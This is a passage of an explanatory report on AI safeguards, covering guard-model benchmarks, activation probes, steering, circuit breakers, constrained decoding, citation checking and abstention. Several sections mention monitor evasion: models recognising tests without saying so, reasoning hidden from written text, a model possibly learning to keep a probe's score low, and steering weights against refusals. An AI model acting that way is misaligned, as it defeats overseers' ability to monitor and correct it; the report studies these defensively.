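| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 did best overall when the researchers also gave credit for nearly complete lists. The average conversation broke between five and seven rules, and a guard that recognised any one of them could block it, so GPT-5.5's 12.9% doesn't mean that it would let 87% of harmful conversations through. The scores also give little information about false positives, because a guard that blocked nearly everything would usually be right on these conversations.

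Exact matches are also rare because every rule is another chance to make a mistake. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 rules right in 52% of conversations and all 29 right in 31%. GPT-5.5's first two scores are close to these figures, so the longer policy could explain much of the drop between them. With 33 rules, the hypothetical model would score 26%, twice what GPT-5.5 achieved, so the invented framework must have made the individual rules harder to apply.

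The score of gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 38.6% to 2.0%, and length can't explain the drop. It recovered to 42.3% when the model judged one rule at a time, which suggests that the model can apply a rule with an exception but has trouble working out which parts of a long policy belong together. A service can attach each exception to its rule in advance, but judging the rules separately would then take about 29 checks per conversation instead of one.

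Zhang and colleagues found that models checking single rules often matched keywords without checking who had said what, so they flagged the chatbot for claims it had only quoted or denied. When rules had exceptions, the models often relied on one suggestive phrase. For example, a guard with the bank's policy might waive rule 1 because the customer mentions a risk questionnaire from another bank. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mostly with the invented framework, where its score for complete or nearly complete lists rose by 14.5 points.

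Models wrote the benchmark's conversations and policies. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels, so a few of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The scores also leave out the 7.9% of cases that GPT-5.5 declined to judge. A service that used it as a guard would have to decide what to do with such cases.

### The order of the rules

Reordering the bank's three rules shouldn't change any verdict, as long as the exception still refers to the right rule. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave four models the same policies with the rules in the original order, reversed and shuffled. Verdicts stayed the same 89.1% of the time for the most consistent model and 65.7% for the least. Reordering lowered the accuracy of DynaGuard, a guard model built to apply written policies, from 81.7% to 74.2%. It raised another guard's accuracy from 60.7% to 67.1%, so the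 original order isn't always the best.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the models used the rules at all. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard did so in only 36%, so it must often have applied a built-in standard of harm instead of the policy. That would be a serious problem for a clinic that permits detailed talk about overdoses, because the guard might block the talk anyway.

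Li and colleagues trained a guard to avoid both problems. They varied the list of rules from one training example to the next, so the model couldn't memorise a rule's position, and they made it name the broken rule in every "unsafe" verdict. The guard does most of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of written words, which made it about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with reasoning. A service that uses an existing guard can at least run its own test cases with the rules in several orders before choosing an order.

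### Differences between languages

A policy that works in English may work much less well in a customer's language. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten African languages. The researchers started from questions that experts in six African countries had written about subjects such as health, law and religion. GPT-5 wrote a short policy for each question, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke it. The researchers then translated everything by machine.

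The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 97.3% when both the policy and the conversation were in English. The score fell to 84.9% when only the conversation was in an African language and to 78.3% when the policy was too. The larger version fell from 95.1% to 81.5% and then to 52.0%, so a larger guard model does not always perform better. A service using either version would do better to keep its policy in English than to machine-translate it.

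Poor translation may explain part of the fall. Machine translations of the policies were often worse than those of the conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the weakest translations, but native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. OpenAI's own results are of little help, because it tested gpt-oss-safeguard in different languages with exam questions, not policies. The larger version answered 85.3% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba.

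Safety can be weaker in English than in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. That study measured models' own refusals of harmful requests, and separate guards may behave differently. But in *UbuntuGuard*, the multilingual guard PolyGuard also did slightly worse in English, with an F1 score of 58.3%, compared with 60.9% when everything was in an African language.

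Training examples written directly in each language seem to help. Zhao and colleagues trained a guard this way, and it had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.93 on their disguised requests in all 13 language settings, including Arabic, Korean and Turkish. All of these languages have plenty of training text. For languages with less, *CREST* (2025) proposes sorting 100 languages into groups and training a classifier on translated examples in one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 languages in all. A service would still have to test such a guard in every language its customers use. When both the policy and the conversation were translated, the models that Abdullahi and colleagues compared misjudged 24% of cases in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja.

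## Reading and changing a model's internal activity

A guard model has to process text that the main model has already processed. A probe avoids most of that extra computation by reading the main model's activations, as in the first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++. Developers can also change the activations to steer the model away from a harmful answer before it writes one. Both approaches require access to the model's activations, which many companies that use AI don't have.

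### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about it so far, including how it relates to the text before it. The word "kill" therefore gets different numbers in a crime story than in a question about a frozen computer program.

Call this list of activations h. A simple probe has a list of weights, w, of the same length, and one extra number, b. It multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

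score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

To find w and b, the developer runs the model on labelled texts and adjusts them until the scores fit the labels. The main model stays the same. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons.

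Suppose an activation contained three numbers instead of the thousands in a real one. Let w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −2, and suppose that at the word "kill" the model computes h = (2, 0.5, 1.5). The total is 4 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95. If the threshold is 0.8, the probe raises an alarm.

With 5,000 numbers per token, this takes about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a large model performs billions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the extra computation is roughly 0.1% of the main model's. This figure is illustrative because the true one is confidential. A separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size would add about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues' better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

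### Averaging over several tokens

The alarm in the example would be a mistake if the user had asked "How do I kill the frozen process?", an ordinary question about closing a program. Suppose the totals for the seven words, before σ, are −4, −4, −3, 3, −3, −4 and −4. Only "kill" is above the threshold. If the probe averages the totals for each group of three neighbouring words, the highest average is (−3 + 3 − 3)/3 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27 and raises no alarm. A harmful passage usually has several high totals in a row, such as 2, 3 and 2, whose average gives a score of 0.91.

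Averaging over too much text causes the opposite error. Suppose an input of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of ten tokens, each with a total of 3, and every other token has a total of −4. The average over the whole input is −3.93, which gives a score of about 0.02, almost the same as without the harmful passage. An average over ten tokens would give a score of 0.95 when it covered that passage. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier.

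### Google's probes and very long inputs

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes only on short inputs, because training one on long inputs cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of code. The harmless long inputs in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens.

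| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average over the whole input | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest single values | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

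An "attention probe" usually weights tokens by importance, but the many harmless tokens still outweighed the few harmful ones. Using the highest value solved that problem but made false alarms more likely on long inputs. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, an input of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of at least one, and an input of 900,000 tokens would almost certainly have one. One design based on the highest values flagged 82.14% of the long harmless inputs. For further tests, the researchers chose a design that takes a weighted average over every group of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result.

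The selected probe was much less accurate on harmless requests that resembled attacks. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, but 6.71% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a past breach had happened, and 11.48% of harmless security conversations over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text instead of the model's internal activity, flagged 14.09% and 19.67% of the same two security groups. Students and defenders would therefore get more false alarms per request than other users, even if the average over all users was small.

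Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by giving one percentage point of false positives on ordinary requests ten times the weight of one percentage point of missed attacks. Because attacks are rare, each missed attack still counts for far more than each false positive. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false positives.

### Two thresholds instead of one

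A probe is most reliable when its score is very high or very low, so Kramár and colleagues gave it two thresholds. The system relies on the probe when the score falls outside them and sends anything in between to a language model. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, it would pass a request that scored 0.05, flag one that scored 0.97 and send one that scored 0.5 to the language model. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the probe can pass an exchange but cannot block one without the second stage.

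Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error estimates overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Google has since put probes into production for Gemini, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use cascades that start with a probe.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Even without such adjustment, the selected probe missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 20.65%. The probes also checked only what users sent, so they could not catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request.

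### A probe that follows a whole session

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which checks both sides of the conversation. The researchers built it for the company's model Beam when it works as an agent. An agent's session can contain hours of harmless work and one harmful command, so the researchers divided each session into passages, such as a request, an action or an explanation. A language model labelled each passage by working through a fixed set of policy questions. The training data included over a million labelled passages.

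Iris is more complex than the formula above. It first reduces the 5,120 numbers for each token to 64, then updates a running summary of the session and computes its score from that summary. A message near the start can therefore affect the score of a command much later. Iris still has only about 350,000 parameters, compared with 501 billion for Beam.

The researchers compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read each passage along with the text before it and applied a written policy.

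| | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% |
| Sessions with harmful content detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |

Iris's main advantage over Kimi K3 is in locating harm within a session. It was far better at finding the harmful passages, though it also flagged more harmless ones, and the two performed similarly at telling which sessions contained any harm. In one test session, a user asked an agent to destroy a company's billing records and described the task as routine clean-up. Iris flagged the request and the agent's command, but Kimi K3 flagged neither.

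Iris's advantage over Kimi K3 could come from its training rather than from reading activations instead of text. Iris was trained on a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage. Separating the two explanations would require comparing Iris with a text classifier trained on the same labels. On single requests outside a longer session, the text monitors did better than Iris at low false positive rates.

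To stop only the harmful part of a session and let the rest of the work continue, a developer needs to know where the harmful part is. Iris was less precise at locating it than its detection rate suggests. In sessions with some harmful content, it flagged 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless sessions. Some of those flags were probably correct, because many of the passages seemed harmful when the researchers reviewed them.

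In about two thirds of the harmful sessions, the first alarm came during or before the first harmful passage. It came later in 28% and never in 6%. A late alarm can still prevent the next step of an attack, but it can't restore a database that has already been deleted.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacking system had never faced Iris, so it had no chance to adapt to it. Of 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, 16 still had at least one successful attack that Iris missed.

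### What the 5% means

The researchers set Iris's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic, but the two figures measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how disruptive the systems are.

The harmless sessions in that set were difficult by design. They came from attempts to misuse agents, from work bought for security testing and from deployed systems. Even the deployment data in the matching test set was far from ordinary traffic, since about 45% of those sessions contained harmful content. The same threshold gave very different results on different material:

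| Harmless sessions | Flagged by Iris |
|---|---:|
| Sessions from Reflection AI's own simulated attacks | 2.48% |
| Sessions from deployed systems | 6.93% |
| Agent sessions from the security company Gray Swan | 19.30% |
| Ordinary coding sessions from a separate collection | 0.56% |

(The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain because it comes from few sessions.)

The false-alarm rates also use different units. Anthropic counted single exchanges, while Reflection AI counted whole sessions, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens, and considered a session flagged if it contained even one false alarm. A service with long sessions can have a low false-alarm rate per exchange and still interrupt many users.

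The choice of material affects how many of Iris's flags are correct. Suppose an operator has 10,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, and Iris catches 94% of the harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 0.56%, it also flags about 56 harmless sessions, so about one flag in seven is correct. At 5.44%, it flags about 543 harmless sessions, and fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. A general coding service might have a false positive rate close to the lower figure, while a company that sells security testing might be closer to the higher one because its customers' legitimate work looks like an attack.

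### Running a probe on a live service

A probe needs little arithmetic, but the service still has to wait for its score before releasing text. When Iris shared the graphics processors that ran Beam, the service produced 4.8% less text with 64 simultaneous users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more processors.

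The operator also has to decide what happens if the probe fails. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that can end an answer when a probe raises an alarm. If the probe takes too long, the software can "fail open" and let the answer continue, or "fail closed" and stop it. Failing open makes sense for a probe that checks the quality of a writing tool's answers, but a service that handles dangerous biology should fail closed. On one widely used system for running models, the answer continues for at least one token after an alarm, so the service may have to hold back the latest tokens.

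Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe. A company that uses a model over the internet usually gets only the text, so it can add a guard model but has to rely on the developer for probes. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can train a probe for its own needs. It will have to train another when it changes models, because a probe's weights fit the activations of only one model.

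### Steering a model towards a safer answer

Steering changes the activations while the model is running. The developer picks a direction, v, associated with some behaviour, and adds a multiple of it:

new h = h + α × v.

Later layers then use the changed numbers. A common way to find v is to record the model's activations when it refuses and when it answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

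Suppose the activations are just two numbers, which average (1, 3) for refusals and (2, 1) for answers, so v = (−1, 2). If a harmful request gives h = (2, 1.5) and α is 0.5, the new activations are (1.5, 2.5), which are much closer to the refusal average. But the same change would move a harmless request at (1.5, 2) to (1, 3), so the model would probably refuse that too. A larger α makes such mistaken refusals more likely and can also garble the text, because the later layers receive combinations of numbers they never handled in training.

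Finding good steering directions may not require training. Each neuron in a model adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron responds to the text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open-weight models by looking at the passages that activated them most, then used those neurons' lists as steering directions. These changed the models' behaviour about as well as directions found by training. The same neurons could detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer without labelled data could therefore start with neurons and train a probe later.

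Steering only when a probe raises an alarm can limit the side effects. Ordinary requests then keep their original activations, and a false alarm leads to a more cautious answer instead of a blocked one. Alfano and colleagues propose using Iris this way, but they measured only how well it detects misuse. Someone with the model's weights can also steer in the opposite direction to make refusals less likely.

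### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker makes a lasting change to the model's weights, so that harmful processing breaks down whenever it starts. Researchers introduced the method in 2024. It trains a copy of the model on two sets of text and compares the copy's activations with the original's. On harmless text, the training penalises any distance between the two, which keeps normal behaviour in place. On harmful text, it penalises similarity in direction:

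penalty = max(0, cos(old h, new h)).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old activations were (3, 4), new activations of (4, 3) would have a penalty of 0.96, and (4, −3) would have none. After training, the later layers no longer receive the information needed to continue a harmful answer, and the model tends to produce broken text. The method doesn't depend on recognising a particular kind of request, so it can work on a jailbreak the developers never saw if the harmful answer involves similar activations.

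O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers made models worse at using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but harmless fine-tuning quickly removed the protection. Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning, which can also work by disrupting activations, may explain why. In public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material, they found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

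Cunningham and colleagues, who built the probes for biological weapons, preferred to leave the main model unchanged. They warned that methods like circuit breakers can affect the model's general performance, complicate its training and make later fixes less flexible. A developer can adjust a probe's threshold in minutes or set a different one for an approved security company. Changing what a circuit breaker blocks requires more training, and the change applies to every customer.

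Broken text is also a poor substitute for a refusal in many fields. It hardly matters if a request for a weapon gets a nonsensical answer, but a person in a suicidal crisis needs a coherent reply, and a security engineer whose legitimate request triggers the mechanism needs to know why the model failed.

### Turning activations into words

A probe can detect only what its developer trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One model describes activations in text, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to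 understand, although in tests they became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic used this method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some situations as tests without mentioning it in its text, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed this.

Such cases may become more common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. This makes reading activations more urgent. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved its focus from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months.

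Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When a user attempts misuse, a text classifier can still check the request and the answer. A model that hides its own misconduct is harder to catch because its text may contain no evidence. Alfano and colleagues did not test whether Iris works against a model that deliberately tries to evade monitoring. They warn that this question matters most if developers use a probe's scores in training, because a model could learn to keep the score low without changing what it does.

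## Limiting answers to valid formats, checked sources and confident claims

Probes and classifiers look for signs that a text is about something harmful, so they are little help with a prescription for ten times the right dose, which may differ from a correct one by a single zero. To prevent harm from wrong answers, developers can restrict an answer's format, use a program to check its sources, or have the model withhold claims when its confidence is low.

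### Allowing only valid forms

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one, usually with some randomness. Constrained decoding adds a step in between. A program compares the text so far with a formal grammar, which is an exact description of every permitted output, and finds the tokens that could come next without breaking it. All other tokens get a probability of zero. The program then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. *GrammarRL* (2026) gives the formula. If M is the set of permitted tokens and p(y) is the model's probability for token y, then

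new p(y) = p(y) / (sum of p(v) over all v in M) if y is in M, and 0 otherwise.

The model picks a token, the program works out a new M, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete.

Suppose a hospital's software accepts prescriptions only as a form with four fields: a drug from a fixed list, a whole number, a unit (mg or micrograms) and the number of doses a day. The model has filled in levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the number 100, and the next field is the unit.

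| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | New probability |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| micrograms | 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 |
| mg | 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 |
| tablets | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| ml | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The form can no longer have "tablets" in the unit field. But one time in four it will give the dose as 100 mg, a thousand times the usual 100 micrograms, and the software will accept it because the form is valid.

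A stricter grammar could prevent this error by permitting only micrograms after "levothyroxine" and setting a maximum dose. It still couldn't ensure that a dose below the maximum is right, because that depends on the patient, and the grammar describes only the form of the answer. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that constrained decoding doesn't guarantee that the output will be finished or that its meaning will be correct.

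A model can reach its length limit halfway through a form, which makes the output useless even though every token was permitted. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating in advance how many tokens are needed to get from each position to a valid ending, then avoiding continuations that would exceed the limit.

Speed is less of a problem than it used to be. For a simple form, the program can list the permitted tokens for every position beforehand and look them up. Programming languages have far more complicated grammars, but the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) finds their permitted tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier methods, and total speed is close to that of unconstrained writing.

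More seriously, the rescaling step can hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model is filling in a child's prescription and the child's weight is missing. It assigns a probability of 0.95 to starting a question about the weight and 0.05 to writing a number. The grammar forbids the question, so rescaling raises the total probability of the numbers to 1, and the nurse sees what looks like an ordinary dose. A strict format can also stop a model from looking up what it needs. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that if the grammar permits only a finished form, the model may be unable to produce the tokens that begin a tool call. A sensible form would therefore accept "refer to pharmacist" in the dose field, and the system would do its lookups before starting the form.

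### Answering from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those documents and cites them. Not every fact has to come from the model's training, and readers can check the sources.

Legal research tools work this way and still often hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements, such as citations of cases that don't exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that companies had advertised some of these tools as free of hallucinations, and that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries in a separate study.

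Those rates may not describe the tools lawyers use now. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change quickly. However, *Commit or Abstain?* compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent decline in invented citations. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

Impressive citations can make an error harder to notice. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors.

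### Checking citations before delivery

A guardrail can check each citation while the answer is still a draft. For a legal answer, it would go through these steps:

1. Find every citation in the draft.
2. Look up each one in a database of court decisions and compare the names, court and year.
3. Search the decision for any words that the draft quotes from it.
4. Judge whether the decision supports the claim.
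5. Check that it still applies in the relevant court and that no later decision has overturned it.

If a citation fails a check, the system can have the model rewrite the passage, or it can remove both the claim and the citation. Removing only the citation would leave the claim unsupported.

Ordinary code can do most of the first three steps, but the fourth requires legal judgement. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest kind of failure. A real decision may come from the wrong jurisdiction, predate a change in the law or concern a different stage of a lawsuit, so a draft can pass every lookup and still mislead the reader.

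The check also has to use a record that the model didn't write. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers who used ChatGPT cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

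*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI systems could do the whole check, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors modelled on those in real filings. The latest models did best, and GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. It also needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. A lawyer can dismiss a wrong flag in a few minutes, while a missed fabrication may lose a case, so this checker could be useful for raising warnings, but it would do a lot of damage if it deleted everything it flagged.

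Even a simple lookup produces false positives, because no database is complete. Suppose a set of filings has 100 citations, 2 of them invented, and the database lacks 5% of real decisions. The lookup will fail for both invented citations and about 5 real ones, so most of the failures are false alarms. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) concludes that a database's coverage determines the hallucination rate that researchers report.

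People also make mistakes in citations. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a study of millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025, which found that roughly 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before lawyers had chatbots. If such errors were independent, a brief with 40 citations would have a 92% chance of containing at least one, so a guardrail that blocked every brief with a defective citation would block nearly all briefs of that length, including those written without AI. Many of these citations still lead a reader to the right case despite a wrong page number or a misspelled name, so a good checker would suggest the closest match instead of treating every defective citation as invented.

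### How many invented citations reach the courts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. The figures for recent months could still rise as more decisions come to light, and courts may also be missing errors subtler than a nonexistent case.

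The database mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, so it can't provide an error rate. Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the total and found no spike in invalid citations after chatbots became common. They also found it very hard to tell AI inventions from human errors at that scale, so human errors could hide a modest increase. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

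The database includes tools sold to lawyers as well as general chatbots. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Only 117 of them named a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product made for lawyers. Another 885 American entries involved people who represented themselves in court. These people are the least likely to subscribe to a commercial legal database, which many of them can't afford, and Liu and colleagues point out that a checker without such access is also at a disadvantage.

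The numbers in science are much larger. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### Making silence better than a guess

A model that can't find support for an answer can abstain by responding "I don't know", but models often guess instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

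Some facts, such as birthdays, are hard to learn because no pattern connects them to anything else. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only its main training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests of language models discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

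The paper's remedy is to make errors cost something. The test states a confidence level, t. A correct answer earns 1, silence earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than silence when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling the pt terms leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t.

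With t = 0.5, an error costs 0.5/0.5 = 1. With t = 0.9, it costs 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| Chance of being correct | Expected score, t = 0.5 | Expected score, t = 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A model that is 70% confident should answer under the mild rule but not under the strict one. This is the blocking rule in another form. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer counts as nine times as bad as withholding a right one, so H = 9B, and the system should withhold any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

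The rule works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to state its confidence along with each answer. The reward is c − (p − c)², where p is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence, but −0.25 if given with 50% confidence. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being right. Each service can then choose its own t without retraining the model, perhaps 0.5 for a quiz game and 0.95 for a pharmacy.

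*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions and found that neither increasing a model's size nor training it to follow instructions consistently made it better at abstaining. Removing key details from a question changed the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. If a model's uncertainty hardly changes when a question omits the time of a child's last insulin injection, the model won't reliably abstain when that information is missing.

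Asking several models and trusting them when they agree doesn't solve this. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) warns that agreement can be a shared error. If five models learned from the same outdated guideline, they will probably all recommend the same outdated treatment.

Withholding an answer can also do harm in medicine, so it is often better to ask for the missing information. *Unanimously Wrong* mentions an earlier system, MediQ, that does this with a follow-up question.

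### Choosing a cut-off that bounds the error rate

A developer who doesn't trust a model's stated confidence can set a cut-off by testing the model on questions with known answers. Conformal methods choose the cut-off to limit the error rate on future questions, even if the confidence scores are very inaccurate.

Suppose a hospital wants wrong answers to reach staff on at most 2% of questions. It collects 999 past questions, has specialists write the correct answers, and records the model's answer and confidence for each. It then counts how many wrong answers would have gone out at various cut-offs. These figures are made up:

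| Cut-off | Questions answered | Wrong answers delivered | (Wrong + 1) / 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 880 | 70 | 7.1% |
| 0.75 | 720 | 38 | 3.9% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 19 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 310 | 4 | 0.5% |

The hospital chooses the lowest cut-off that keeps the last column at or below 2%, which here is 0.85. The extra 1 counts the next question as a wrong answer, because nobody knows its answer yet. If that question comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so on average it can't be worse than they are. The chance that it gets a wrong answer is therefore at most 2%, averaged over the sets of past questions the hospital might have collected.

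The bound applies to all questions, including those the model does not answer. In this example, 19 of the 600 answers staff received were wrong, or about 3.2%. The error rate can also be much higher than average for some groups, such as patients with a rare disease.

For multiple-choice questions, a related method returns every option the model can't rule out. The developer chooses the cut-off so that the list contains the correct option at least, for example, 95% of the time. If the list has one option, the model is fairly sure. If it has several, a person should decide. *Knowing When to Abstain* found this kind of method generally robust for identifying overconfident medical answers, though it called for more study of how well some companies' closed models judge their own confidence. According to *Unanimously Wrong*, many other abstention systems choose their thresholds by rule of thumb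 and can't offer any bound on their error rate.

The limit fails when new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose the hospital collected its 999 questions on adult wards and then opens a children's ward, which soon supplies 10% of all questions. If the model gives confident wrong answers to 30% of those and the rate for adults stays at 2%, the overall rate becomes 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, more than twice the promised limit. The system would not detect the increase, because the model is just as confident as before. A new drug or a revised guideline could have the same effect. After each such change, the hospital would have to collect new questions with correct answers, and the old limit would be unreliable until then.

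### Voting rules and other records

Questions about how to vote have official answers, but those answers change often and are spread across many sources. The United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*. If a chatbot gives last year's deadline, someone may lose their chance to vote, and that can't be corrected after election day.

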